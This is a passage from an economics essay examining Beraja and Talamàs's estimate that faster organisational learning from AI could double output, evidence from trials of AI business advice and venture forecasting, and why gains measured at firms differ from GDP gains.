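Higher output also lowers prices, which could drive some firms out of business. Beraja and Talamàs assume that the value of closing a firm falls in line with profits, so lower prices do not change any owner's decision about whether to close. They also exclude technologies that would give owners new information about their prospects after opening. Such technologies might lead some owners to close earlier and others to stay open longer, and current data cannot show how many would do each.

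These restrictions make the result robust to many details of the model but limit which technologies it can evaluate. Beraja and Talamàs could set different maturity ages for know-how and screening, provided that screening looks at least as far ahead. This would require data that follow individual establishments over time, which are often not public.

### Deriving the formula

VOLT is output with faster learning divided by output without it. The number of workers is the same in both cases and cancels out, leaving:

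VOLT = (M′/M × z̄′/z̄)^(1−ν)

Primes mark values with faster learning. The first ratio, M′/M, depends only on how long firms last. If 100 firms open each year, there are 1,000 firms at any time when each lasts 10 years, and 7,000 when each lasts 70 years. M′/M therefore equals ℓ, the average lifespan of firms that reach maturity divided by the average lifespan of all firms.

The second ratio equals y, the size of mature firms relative to the average firm, because size measures knowledge. With faster learning, a firm spends its early years with the knowledge of a firm that has just matured, and its later years with the knowledge that mature firms have now. Beraja and Talamàs average the two according to how many years a firm spends in each stage. The formula is then:

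VOLT = (y × ℓ)^(1−ν)

### The American figures

The Census Bureau records how many American establishments there are in each age group, how many people they employ and how many close each year. An establishment is a single workplace, so a company with ten shops has ten of them. The records don't include output, so Beraja and Talamàs use employment to measure size.

They estimate lifespans in the way that demographers estimate life expectancy, by applying the 2023 closure rate at each age to an imaginary group of new establishments. The average lifespan comes to 9.8 years. The oldest group in the data opened before 1977 and closes at a rate of about 4.7% a year, which means that its members can expect roughly another 21 years. An establishment that reaches the age of 47 therefore lasts 68 years on average, or 7.0 times as long as the average establishment. Those in the oldest group also employ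 49 people on average, compared with 18 for all establishments, so y is 2.69. This gives:

VOLT = (2.69 × 7.00)^0.25 = 2.08

Total organisation capital rises almost nineteenfold, but falling returns reduce this to a doubling of output.

Faster learning over shorter periods brings smaller gains. The survival rates in the table follow from the lifespans that Beraja and Talamàs report, and the other figures are their estimates.

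| Years of learning skipped | New establishments that last that long | ℓ | y | Gain if ν = 0.70 | Gain if ν = 0.75 | Gain if ν = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 1.27 | 1.10 | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| 6 | 42% | 1.92 | 1.22 | 29% | 24% | 19% |
| 11 | 25% | 2.60 | 1.35 | 46% | 37% | 29% |
| 21 | 11% | 3.82 | 1.59 | 72% | 57% | 43% |
| 47 | 2% | 7.00 | 2.69 | 141% | 108% | 80% |

The result is sensitive to ν, which Beraja and Talamàs take from earlier research rather than estimate. If returns fall more slowly as firms grow, one firm can apply its knowledge across many workers, and the economy gains less from having more firms or better-informed ones. If ν were 0.9, which is outside the range they consider, the same data would imply a gain of 34% instead of 108%.

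The formula also covers an economy in which returns do not fall but each firm sells a slightly different product, so more firms mean more variety. The exponent is then 1/(σ−1), where σ measures how readily customers switch between products. Beraja and Talamàs treat a σ of 4 as equivalent to their ν of 0.75. But the formula in their appendix gives an exponent of one third and a VOLT of 2.66 when σ is 4. An exponent of one quarter requires a σ of 5.

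The result is also 2.66 in a different case, in which people work more when wages rise. The additional gain comes partly from longer hours, so it overstates how much better off people would be.

### Where the extra firms come from

Most of the doubling depends on having seven times as many firms. With the same number of workers, the average establishment would shrink from 18 employees to fewer than three. If each establishment needed one full-time manager, managers would rise from about 5% of the workforce to 38%.

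Atkeson and Kehoe assumed instead that the economy has a fixed number of managers, each able to run one firm. When Beraja and Talamàs adopt this assumption, the lifespan effect disappears and the size effect alone guarantees a gain of 28% (2.69^0.25 = 1.28). The actual gain could be higher, because more productive firms would bid up managers' pay while prices fell. This might force the least productive firms to close earlier, which would raise average productivity further.

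With a fixed number of firms, skipping six years of learning would be worth at least 5%, and skipping eleven years at least 8%. The second figure is close to the 6.8% that Aghion and Bunel estimated for TFP by adding up savings on tasks. The large gap between the two methods' estimates therefore depends partly on whether AI can increase the number of firms, which no study of tasks measures.

The fixed flow of new firms is also a stronger assumption than it appears. At current closure rates, only about 2 in 100 new establishments last 47 years. In the hypothetical economy, the same number open each year as now, but all of them last that long, so about fifty times as many long-lived businesses would have to open each year. Warning founders off bad projects would not be enough to achieve this, because each founder who abandons a bad project would also have to find a good one.

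Beraja and Talamàs suggest this might be possible because founders might direct their efforts towards better kinds of ideas, or because there might already be many more ideas than investors can fund. The full doubling would require at least fifty ideas for each one investors fund. If most founders had only one idea and gave it up after a bad forecast, fewer firms would open and the total number of firms might fall.

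The assumption is much more plausible for shorter periods. About 42% of new establishments last six years, so the number opening each year that will last that long would need to rise by a factor of only 2.4. The 24% gain is therefore a more credible guide to what a good forecasting tool might achieve than the doubling is, though it still requires perfect forecasts.

The value of screening falls quickly when forecasts are imperfect. Suppose AI raised the share of new establishments that last 47 years from 2% to 4%. Given the published lifespans, the average lifespan would rise from 9.8 to about 10.9 years, and the lifespan effect would be about 3% instead of 63%.

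### Know-how and selection

With ν at 0.75, the lifespan effect alone would raise output by 63% and the size effect alone by 28%. These are 58% and 26% of the total gain, and the remaining 16% comes from the two effects multiplying each other. IESE Insight's *How organizational learning may determine AI's economic impact* attributed roughly three quarters of the gain to longer lifespans, a figure that implicitly includes this 16%.

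Splitting the gain into size and lifespan effects shows how it would appear in the data, but does not establish that choosing better projects matters more than know-how. A firm that knows more when it is young is also less likely to fail. If AI improved only know-how, many firms would probably last longer, and the split would count part of that benefit as a lifespan effect.

Beraja and Talamàs find that perfect screening would raise output by at least 63%, even with no improvement in know-how, if young firms that will survive are at least as productive as young firms that will close. Better know-how might also be worth a great deal on its own. The two values overlap, so a large figure for one does not imply a small figure for the other.

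### When size is a poor measure of knowledge

A young firm may be small for reasons other than inexperience. Banks may refuse to lend to it, or regulations may cost it more per worker than they cost an established competitor. Beraja and Talamàs represent such obstacles as a tax on labour that young firms pay and mature ones do not. In their calculation, AI gives young firms knowledge but does not remove these obstacles.

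VOLT falls from 2.08 to 1.91 if the obstacles are equivalent to a 10% tax, to 1.75 at 20%, and to 1.61 at 30%. The last figure is slightly below the 1.63 that comes from lifespans alone, so obstacles that large would eliminate the entire productivity gain. In an economy with a fixed number of firms, almost none of the guaranteed 28% would then remain.

Distortions at mature firms have the opposite effect. A firm with market power may keep its prices high and employ fewer people than its knowledge would justify, so its size understates that knowledge. If young firms faced obstacles 20% smaller than those of mature firms, VOLT would be 2.50.

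A single year of data also cannot separate the effect of an establishment's age from the effect of when it opened. Skipping 26 years of learning raises output by 65%, so about two fifths of the full gain comes from the step between 26 and 47 years, where relative size rises from 1.70 to 2.69. Establishments that opened before 1977 might be large because many are hospitals and factories, which were large from the start. Beraja and Talamàs partly address this by repeating the calculation for each industry. Weighting the industries by value added gives a VOLT of 1.92, so differences between industries probably account for little of the doubling.

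Firms within the same industry still differ. Old dealers in building materials employ only 67% as many people as the average dealer, probably because newer shops started with a better design, possibly a larger format. Taken literally, the formula implies that giving new dealers the knowledge of old ones would make the industry 10% less productive. Beraja and Talamàs show that their standard formula understates the gain from faster learning when new firms start with better technology than old ones did.

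### Perfect learning from the first day

The economy would reach the full doubling only if the technology worked perfectly and every firm had it. Babina and colleagues find that AI jobs can build organisation capital, which makes some effect plausible, but nobody has measured how many years of learning AI saves a new firm. The calculation also takes the knowledge of mature firms as given. If automation deprives beginners of training, as Ide fears, there would be less of that knowledge to pass on.

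Beraja and Talamàs leave out adoption costs and the transition, but their assumption of a constant flow of new firms implies that the transition would be slow. If every founder had perfect forecasts from tomorrow and existing firms closed at the usual rates, there would be about 1.4 times as many firms as now after ten years, and slightly fewer than five times as many after 47 years. The sevenfold increase behind the doubling would take even longer.

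Output would rise sooner than the number of firms, because each new firm would also start with mature know-how. On the same assumptions, output would be about 35% higher after ten years. That figure is an upper limit, not a forecast, because no real technology will reach every founder in a day and always work without error. It is still easier to compare with a ten-year estimate like Acemoglu's than the doubling is.

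The model also treats business failure purely as waste. In many theories of growth, new firms bring better products and drive out older ones, and closures free workers for more productive jobs. Some founders try ideas that look bad but turn out to be important. A forecasting tool trained on earlier businesses might discourage those ideas, and the model omits this loss because its new firms never invent anything that makes existing ones obsolete. On the other hand, it also omits the benefits of helping existing firms recognise sooner that they should close or change direction.

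### Differences between industries

Across almost 80 American industries, VOLT ranges from 1.27 for dealers in building materials to 3.41 for couriers and messengers. The average is 1.96.

| Industry | ℓ | y | VOLT | Exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couriers and messengers | 13.97 | 9.63 | 3.41 | 0.25 |
| Clothing manufacturing | 21.81 | 3.17 | 2.88 | 0.26 |
| Education | 8.53 | 5.78 | 2.65 | 0.38 |
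| Road haulage | 13.56 | 3.51 | 2.63 | 0.31 |
| Securities and investments | 6.05 | 5.13 | 2.36 | 0.56 |
| Professional services | 7.46 | 2.85 | 2.15 | 0.55 |
| Specialty trades in construction | 7.36 | 2.92 | 2.15 | 0.22 |
| Publishing | 7.86 | 1.30 | 1.79 | 0.63 |
| Building-material dealers | 3.87 | 0.67 | 1.27 | 0.32 |

The exposure scores come from the same task ratings that Acemoglu used. Their correlation with VOLT is only 0.1, and a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about a third of the time. Language models can help with much of the work in publishing, for example, but old publishers are only slightly larger than average, so new ones have relatively little to gain by catching up.

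This does not make VOLT a better guide than exposure scores to where AI will raise output. Exposure scores measure whether AI can do the work, and VOLT measures how far young firms lag behind old ones, but neither shows whether AI can close that gap. Beraja and Talamàs suggest that couriers and clothing manufacturers may need robots more than language models, because so much of their work is physical. But a robot that sorts parcels makes a task cheaper, which is a different gain from teaching a new courier firm what an old one knows.

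The courier result may also reflect two kinds of business, since the industry includes both national parcel carriers and local messenger firms. If the oldest establishments are mostly large sorting centres and the youngest are mostly small delivery firms, learning more would not make a local firm nearly ten times larger.

The industry estimates also depend on how customers respond to lower prices. If they buy much more, the industry can attract workers from elsewhere, and the median VOLT rises from 1.90 to between 2.79 and 6.47. But customers may switch easily between firms in the same industry, which reduces the benefit of having more firms. Beraja and Talamàs give an example in which the two effects roughly cancel.

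### From faster learning to codification

The explanation for the doubling of output changed during 2026. The March paper and the earlier IESE Insight article both describe a technology that speeds up learning and improves predictions. On 11 August, the abstract for a webinar by Beraja still began with Beraja and Talamàs's description of organisations that learn over time and form beliefs about their prospects. By 3 September, IESE had updated its article to say that AI could double output by expanding the knowledge that people can codify and spread between firms. The new explanation is closer to Talamàs's earlier argument that AI lets machines work without codified instructions.

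The estimated ratio is still about 2, but the industries that stand out are different.

| Group | Earlier article | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High exposure, high value | Data processing, film and sound, education, securities | Education, professional services, wholesale intermediation |
| High exposure, low value | Publishing, credit, telecommunications | Publishing, outpatient healthcare |
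| Low exposure, high value | Couriers, clothing, road haulage | Road haulage, food manufacturing, building construction |
| Low exposure, low value | Building-material dealers, petrol stations, mining | Specialty trades, repair services, metal manufacturing |

The estimates behind the groups appear to have changed, as well as the examples. In March, professional services and specialty trades had the same VOLT of 2.15, so no single cutoff could have put one in the high-value group and the other in the low-value group. IESE explains that plumbers, mechanics and other experienced tradespeople can already bring a new firm much of the knowledge it needs. That is a good reason to expect less from AI in those trades, but the March formula did not include it. If young firms could already hire people with the know-how, their small size would have to come from something other than a lack of knowledge.

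Codified knowledge can reach new firms without old firms sharing their secrets, but it would not obviously let a founder predict which projects will fail, and the September article does not treat prediction separately. The March proof requires screening so that the lifespans in the Census data still apply. If firms only gained better know-how, some that now fail would survive for an unknown number of years, and the proof would no longer establish the ratio of 2.

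### Knowledge that stays in relationships

*The business of business is relationships* (Coyle, 2026) divides a firm's intangible assets into two groups. Knowledge capital is codified, and a firm can sell or transfer it. Organisational intangibles consist of relationships with employees, suppliers and customers, and depend on tacit knowledge of a particular context, which Coyle expects to resist codification. Competitors find organisational intangibles hard to copy, so Coyle expects them to remain a source of advantage as firms adopt AI. *Discussion of "Is Generative AI coming for intangibles?"* (Jona-Lasinio, 2026) gives software as an example of knowledge capital and a firm's operating model as an example of an organisational intangible.

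At the courier firm, software could record which hospital entrance accepts deliveries after four o'clock, and a new firm could use that information. The hospital's porter may also open a locked door for a driver he has known for ten years. A new firm could learn this from the records, but the porter would still not open the door for its drivers.

The boundary between the two groups can move. In slides for a February talk, Coyle (2026) called the classification arbitrary and listed assets that might change category through codification, including custom software, predictive analytics and the development of new professional services. She also asked where an AI agent would belong. An agent that has handled a customer's orders for years might contain a lot of information about that relationship, which a firm could copy along with the agent even if it could not copy the customer's trust.

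Coyle's argument is mainly about which firms will outperform their competitors, whereas Beraja and Talamàs estimate total output, so both can be right. If every courier obtained the same codified knowledge, none would gain an advantage, but the city would still get more deliveries. Relationships would then explain most of the differences between firms. *AI Will Transform Business, Not Just Jobs* (Coyle, 2026) also encourages business leaders to raise productivity across the economy by using AI to strengthen their organisations' capabilities.

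The two accounts conflict over how much of a mature firm's advantage a newcomer could acquire. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, represents this as a single number, the share of a firm's tasks that depend on knowledge that could not be learned from any other firm's output. In the model, AI suppliers eventually codify the tacit knowledge behind the other tasks, whatever any one firm does. Many courier firms probably know how rain affects delivery times, but only one has the arrangement with the porter.

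The March model can be used to estimate roughly how much this share matters. Suppose AI could bring young firms only halfway to the mature level of organisation capital, because the rest lies in relationships they have not yet formed. The formula for partial learning in the appendix to Beraja and Talamàs implies that the gain in output would fall from 108% to 88%. If the number of firms were fixed, the guaranteed gain would fall from 28% to 15%. The first figure changes little because it still assumes that founders can identify in advance which projects will last. That would be harder if a firm's survival also depended on relationships it had not yet formed when it opened.

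## Why strategic decisions leave little usable data

The doubling that Beraja and Talamàs calculate requires founders to know in advance which projects will last. Choosing a project is a strategic decision, as are entering a market, choosing a product and closing a division. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) describes strategic decisions as choices among long-term courses of action that can determine how a firm performs. If AI improved such decisions, it could raise output considerably, but economists have very little data for estimating by how much.

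Support calls are much easier to study than strategic decisions. Many concern the same few problems, and the company soon knows whether the agent solved them. An agent who takes 20 calls a day takes 1,000 in ten weeks. If a courier firm considers entering a new city once every five years, 1,000 such firms would need five years to make as many decisions.

Mamede (2026) suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economy* that AI raises measured productivity quickly under three conditions. The data must show clearly which inputs lead to good results, the firm must have enough of those data, and its staff must act on what the AI produces. Support calls usually meet the first two conditions, but strategic decisions usually meet neither.

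### Few decisions and slow results

A courier firm that has entered two cities in twenty years has too few results to separate good judgement from luck. Researchers can pool many firms to get more cases, but the cases are then less alike, and a courier's experience of entering a city may be of little use to a bakery.

The results also take years to arrive. A new depot might lose money for three years before it makes a profit, and fuel prices, competitors and managers will all have changed by then. The AI model that recommended the depot will probably be obsolete too.

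Even then, nobody can observe the alternative. If the new depot earns $50,000 a year, the firm still doesn't know what it would have earned by spending the money on more vans at home. A support company, by contrast, can compare similar calls with and without AI. In *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, an episode of the podcast Justified Posteriors, the economist says that there may never be enough data to predict some human judgements. He adds that prediction also needs a model of how the world works, because nobody can see the counterfactual. He suspects that language models build something like this from text, but knows of no rigorous work on the question.

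Written records usually omit the reasoning behind strategic decisions. The minutes of a meeting may show that the owners approved a depot, but not which options they rejected or what they expected a competitor to do. A researcher who later sees the depot fail can't tell whether the owners reasoned badly or had bad luck.

Surveys of AI use have a similar gap. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) compares studies of AI in firms by whether they distinguish what firms use it for. Researchers in one German study recorded five areas of use but combined them into a single index. They found that firms using AI were more productive, but the index cannot show whether strategic uses contributed.

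No earlier technology advised firms on strategic decisions at scale. Robots did physical work, and spreadsheets could calculate the consequences of a plan, but managers still had to propose it. Financial trading is a closer precedent, since algorithms now make over 78% of trading decisions, according to figures that Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim cite. But trading relies mostly on numbers and produces profits and losses quickly, while strategy relies on reports, memos and conversations, which computers could hardly use before language models.

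Even a good historical record could mislead firms once their competitors use the same tools. Suppose 80% of couriers that entered a medium-sized city with no local rival made a profit. If AI recommends the same city to five firms and they all enter, all five could lose money, because the 80% figure comes from a time when firms usually entered alone. *Organizing Intelligence* (Gonzalez, 2026), a research summary from Google DeepMind, lists this kind of monoculture among the risks of using AI for strategic decisions.

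Venture investing may already be an example. Bissoto (2024), in *Venture Selection Via Machine Learning*, tested models on startups they had not seen during training. The models' choices put 55% more money into successful startups than an average investor of similar size did, and 52% less into failures. But startups' success has become harder to predict in recent years, and Bissoto suggests that investors who use these methods may be part of the reason.

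### How many firms a trial would need

Researchers can get around the missing alternative by giving AI advice to a random half of a group of firms and comparing average profits. The difficulty is that profits vary widely for reasons unrelated to the advice. The number of firms needed in each half is roughly:

n ≈ 16 × (s ÷ d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of profits and d is the gain researchers want to detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, and the 2 accounts for profits varying in both halves.

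If profits average $100,000 with a standard deviation of $100,000, and AI advice raises average profit by 5%, the trial needs 16 × (100,000 ÷ 5,000)², or 6,400, firms in each half to detect the gain. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many firms.

| Gain in average profit | Firms needed in total |
|---|---|
| 20% | 800 |
| 10% | 3,200 |
| 5% | 12,800 |
| 1% | 320,000 |

These figures assume that every firm has a decision to make and follows the advice. If each firm faces a major decision once every five years, researchers must enrol 64,000 firms to observe 12,800 decisions in one year. If only half the firms then follow the advice, the average gain falls to 2.5%, and the trial needs 256,000 firms.

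Adjusting for firms' earlier profits can reduce the number of firms a trial needs. If profits before and after the trial have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment removes about half the variance, so the trial needs about half as many firms. The adjustment helps less when a firm enters a new market or closes a division, because its past profits then predict its future profits less well.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

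*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this kind with 640 small business owners in Kenya. A random group received access to a WhatsApp adviser that used the language model GPT-4, and the others received standard business guides. Some owners asked about strategic matters, such as which products to add, and others wanted help with daily problems, such as raising healthy chickens.

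The researchers surveyed the owners three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began. They combined revenue and profits into one index and adjusted for earlier performance. They estimated that the adviser raised the index by 0.05 standard deviations on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16, so they could not rule out an average effect of zero.

This range is easier to understand when converted into profits. Before the trial, monthly profits ran from 2,650 Kenyan shillings at the 5th percentile to over 55,000 at the 95th. If profits follow the skewed distribution common for incomes, their standard deviation is slightly larger than their average. The index is not quite the same as profit, but converted roughly in this way, the range runs from a loss of about 6% to a gain of at least 16%.

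The trial is therefore good evidence against an average gain of 30% over two months, but not against a gain of 5%, which would be valuable from an adviser that costs very little. To show that the effect was close to zero, researchers would need a much narrower interval, such as −1% to 1%. If profits vary as much as in the calculation above, that would take about 150,000 firms before any adjustment for earlier profits.

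The average also appears to combine gains and losses. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the later journal version, reports that the adviser lowered performance by nearly 10% among owners who had been doing worst at the start and may have raised it by over 15% among those who had been doing best. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, so they are less likely to have found the difference by trying many ways of dividing the sample.

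The weaker and stronger performers asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The weaker performers tended to choose generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and advertising more. The stronger ones found changes that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a popular new detergent for a car wash.

Among the customer-support agents, by contrast, beginners gained most, but their assistant already tended to suggest replies like those of the best agents. The Kenyan owners each received nearly two dozen suggestions on average and had to judge for themselves which would work. If few owners can choose well among suggestions, more advice alone will not make a weak firm resemble a strong one.

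### Showing startups where to use AI

In *Mapping AI into Production*, a 2026 working paper, Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning report a much larger effect from an experiment with 515 startups in a training programme. Every startup received access to advanced AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A random group of 255 also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the other 260 attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

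The startups that studied these cases found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also sought 39.5% less outside investment, while their demand for labour did not change.

Both groups had AI, so this experiment measures the value of knowing where to use it, not the effect of having it. Reorganising a company around AI is itself a strategic decision, but here people supplied the examples and founders made the choice. The result is strong evidence that managers' decisions affect how much they gain from AI, but much weaker evidence that AI makes better strategic decisions than they do.

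The revenue figure also needs care, because the gains were largest among the top 10% of startups. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, in *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, describes one that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme. If revenue had averaged $2,000 in the comparison group and $3,800 in the other group, a dozen such startups could account for the whole difference.

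The result for customers is less open to this objection, because each startup counts once however much it sells. According to *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, a summary of the paper, the share of startups with paying customers was 11 percentage points higher in the group that studied the cases, or about 28 more startups out of 255.

Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) registered their plans in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* when the programme began, listing revenue as a secondary outcome and survival six months after the programme as one of three primary outcomes. The working paper appeared in March 2026, before those six months had passed, so its results cover early sales but not whether the companies survived.

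### Predicting which ventures will succeed

Researchers can ask AI to predict which ventures will do well instead of giving firms advice and waiting for their profits. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) did this with 30 American technology projects raising money on Kickstarter. All the projects launched after the models' training data ended, so the data could not have included their outcomes. The models compared every pair of projects, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more.

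The researchers scored each set of predictions with a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship to the outcome. People, including 346 managers and three trained investors, scored between 0.04 and 0.45. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74 and put about 79% of pairs in the right order. Combining its predictions with human ones brought no improvement.

This is good evidence that AI can judge some business proposals better than experienced people, and models have improved since. But the 870 comparisons all concern the same 30 projects, so a few surprising results could change the scores noticeably. *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026), a University of Michigan announcement, describes the task as predicting the success of new ventures, but success here meant the amount raised, and a project can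 raise a lot of money for a product that never makes a profit.

Earlier studies often compared AI's work with that of experts instead of checking it against outcomes. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim compared business plans written by a language model with those of entrepreneurs applying to a startup programme. In another study, they compared a model's ratings of plans with those of investors. They concluded that, in these settings, AI could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as people.

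The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with the investors' ratings, but this does not show that either set was accurate. If confident writing raises both sets of ratings, they will correlate even when confident founders do no better than others. People also scored low in the Kickstarter study, which is another reason not to treat human opinion as the correct answer.

In *Generative AI-powered venture screening*, Vismara, Latifi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent sort 61,814 young companies from a German venture capital firm's records into investment categories, rather than predict which would succeed. The agent was 537 times as fast as a human analyst, assuming the analyst would need two hours per company. Its categories were about as distinct as the analyst's on one measure and better separated on another.

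Vismara and colleagues did not test whether the agent picked companies that would succeed, because investment itself makes success more likely. If investors fund the companies an agent recommends, those companies may do better even if the agent chose them at random. The researchers measured a saving on the task of sorting companies. A task-based estimate could include that saving, but the saving does not show that investors would make better choices.

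Researchers can also test AI on old cases whose outcomes they already know, so they don't have to wait for results. But the model's training data may include those outcomes. For example, text from 2025 used to train a model may mention that a company founded in 2020 closed in 2023. The model can then correctly answer a test question about whether the company will survive by drawing on that text instead of making a forecast. Removing the company's name may not prevent this if the product is enough to identify the company.

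Kleinert and colleagues found signs of this problem when they tested language models on 171 pitches from new ventures. The models' evaluations matched real fundraising results well. The models also seemed to predict which ventures would survive, but much of that accuracy came from earlier exposure to online traces of some ventures.

Using only companies founded after the training data ended solves this problem but again requires a long wait for results. Nobody will know until 2031 whether a company founded in 2026 survives for five years, and firms will be using different models by then. The Kickstarter study avoided both problems by predicting an outcome that was known quickly, but it measured fundraising instead of long-term performance.

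Survival can also be a misleading measure of good decisions, although it determines which projects founders choose in Beraja and Talamàs's model. In *Learning to Quit?*, Bailey, Fehder and colleagues (2024) randomly offered business training to some of 553 science and technology startups. Founders who received the training were more likely to close their companies, and did so sooner. Among the companies that continued, those whose founders received training were more likely to raise outside funding.

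The training may have helped founders recognise bad projects and stop wasting time on them. If AI gave equally useful advice, survival rates might fall, and a study that counted every closure as a failure would make the advice look harmful.

### From a good forecast to a better decision

Forecasting contests offer many more results than business decisions do, and AI now does very well in them. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before.

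A separate Metaculus comparison ended in a statistical tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. In spring 2025, their lead had been about 20 points.

These results show that AI can match very good human forecasters on questions that somebody else has written and that have a clear answer on a known date. A manager must first work out which question to ask. That question is usually conditional, such as how much a depot would earn if the firm opened it. If the firm decides against the depot, nobody can score the forecast.

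A better forecast is also worth nothing to the firm unless it changes a decision. Suppose a new depot would bring the courier firm $300,000 if it succeeded and cost it $200,000 if it failed. Opening it makes sense if the chance of success is above 40%. If the manager estimates 70% and AI correctly estimates 50%, the firm opens the depot either way and gains nothing from the better forecast.

If AI instead correctly estimates 30%, the firm should stay out. Opening the depot would lose $50,000 on average (0.3 × $300,000 − 0.7 × $200,000), so the forecast is worth that much, but only if the manager believes it. To measure the gain in output, a researcher would need to know how often AI changes such decisions, how much is at stake each time, and how much of any extra profit is taken from rivals, none of which can be learned from a contest score.

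### Simulated markets and randomised advice

In a simulation, researchers can see what would have happened under a different decision, which they can't do in a real market. They can run the same imaginary city with and without a new depot, and repeat the comparison thousands of times in an afternoon. But the simulated profits depend on rules that the designer chose, so Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde do not regard success in a business simulation as evidence of foresight about uncertain real outcomes.

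If a simulation's designer assumes that customers will change courier for a 5% discount, an AI will score well in the simulation by recommending price cuts. Real customers may care more about having a driver they trust, in which case the same advice would lose money. Running the simulation more often makes the average more precise but doesn't correct the assumption. Language models that imitate customers can replace the designer's rules, but the results then depend on how accurate the imitation is. Gonzalez notes that researchers still disagree about how reliable such models are for important decisions.

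Randomising advice avoids the need for invented customers, but firms without AI are becoming harder to find for the comparison group. When Otis and colleagues began recruiting in 2023, they could give half the owners a guide and not mention AI. In a trial today, many of those owners would probably ask a chatbot anyway. If AI advice raised profits by 5% and half the comparison group got equally good advice elsewhere, the measured difference would be only about 2.5%. Detecting it would take about 51,200 firms instead of 12,800. A smaller trial could easily find no significant difference even though the advice worked.

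## Why gains in firms do not add up to gains in GDP

Even a trial in which nobody in the comparison group used AI would measure only how much better firms with AI did than firms without it. AI's effect on GDP can be much smaller or much larger than that difference, because firms that use AI also affect the ones that don't.

### Two couriers in one city

Suppose two courier firms in a city each deliver 1,000 parcels a day. One starts using AI to identify its rival's customers and write offers to them. Soon it delivers 1,210 parcels a day, and its rival delivers 800. A researcher who compares the two firms finds that the one with AI grew by 41 percentage points more, but total deliveries in the city rose by only 0.5%, from 2,000 to 2,010 a day. Most of the firm's gain came from taking its rival's customers, which economists call business stealing.

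Now suppose the first firm instead uses AI to find a better order for loading vans, and delivers 10% more parcels with the same drivers. One driver then joins the rival and brings the method with him or her, and the rival delivers 8% more. Economists call such benefits to other firms spillovers. The same comparison now gives a difference of only 2 points, although the city gets 9% more parcels.

| | Business stealing | Spillover |
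|---|---|---|
| Change at the firm with AI | +21% | +10% |
| Change at its rival | −20% | +8% |
| Difference between them | 41 points | 2 points |
| Change in the city's deliveries | +0.5% | +9% |

In both cases, the total follows from the same formula:

change in total output = s × d + c

AI changes total output by s × d + c, where s is adopters' initial share of output, d is the difference in output growth between adopters and non-adopters, and c is the change AI causes in non-adopters' output. Total output rises by 0.5 × 41 − 20 = 0.5% in the business-stealing case and by 0.5 × 2 + 8 = 9% in the spillover case. A comparison of the two firms estimates only d, because subtracting one firm's change from the other's cancels anything that affects both equally, such as cheaper mapping software or a higher electricity price.

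Choosing the adopters at random makes the two groups similar at the start, but it doesn't solve this problem because one group can still take the other's customers or copy its methods. Comparing whole cities would capture these effects within each city, but effects that cross city boundaries would still cancel out, and there is no United States without AI to use as a comparison for the whole country. Macroeconomists call c the missing intercept and usually need a model to estimate it.

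Some evidence is compatible with business stealing. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas's review of the evidence up to March 2026, summarises an earlier study by Babina and coauthors, which covers companies that hired AI-skilled staff before 2018.

 

Companies whose AI workforce grew by one standard deviation more had about 20% higher sales and 18% more employees over eight years, but neither sales per worker nor total factor productivity rose. Their industries also became more concentrated. If the extra employees would have produced as much elsewhere, total output hardly changed. But the growth came with new products, which customers may have valued more than the ones they replaced, so these results don't establish that the extra sales came at rivals' expense.

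Studies of whole markets can avoid part of the problem. Reimers and Waldfogel studied book publishing between 2022 and 2025. The number of new releases tripled and their average quality fell, but the researchers estimate that readers could eventually gain 25% to 50% more from the market. Comparing authors who used AI with those who didn't would have shown who sold more books, but not the gain to readers. GDP would also miss much of that gain, because it measures what readers spend and not how much they enjoy a wider choice.

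### From adopters to the economy

Even if firms that adopt AI take no business from rivals and create no spillovers, their gains raise national output only in proportion to their share of it. Imas cites a study of more than 12,000 European firms in which adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%. If adopters produced 40% of national output and nothing changed elsewhere, a 4% rise in their output would raise the national total by 1.6%.

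That share is hard to establish. 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Federal Reserve staff paper, gives adoption rates of about 20% of American firms in one survey and 58% to 78% in others. A broad definition includes firms that use AI lightly, so multiplying the gain at heavy users by a broad adoption rate will overstate the total. More than 40% of workers used AI at work by early 2026, but only about 10% used it every day.

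Time that workers save may also never become output. In a 2024 survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, AI users said that it saved them 5% to 6% of their working hours, which is about 1.4% of hours across all workers. Some users may have spent the saved time on longer breaks.

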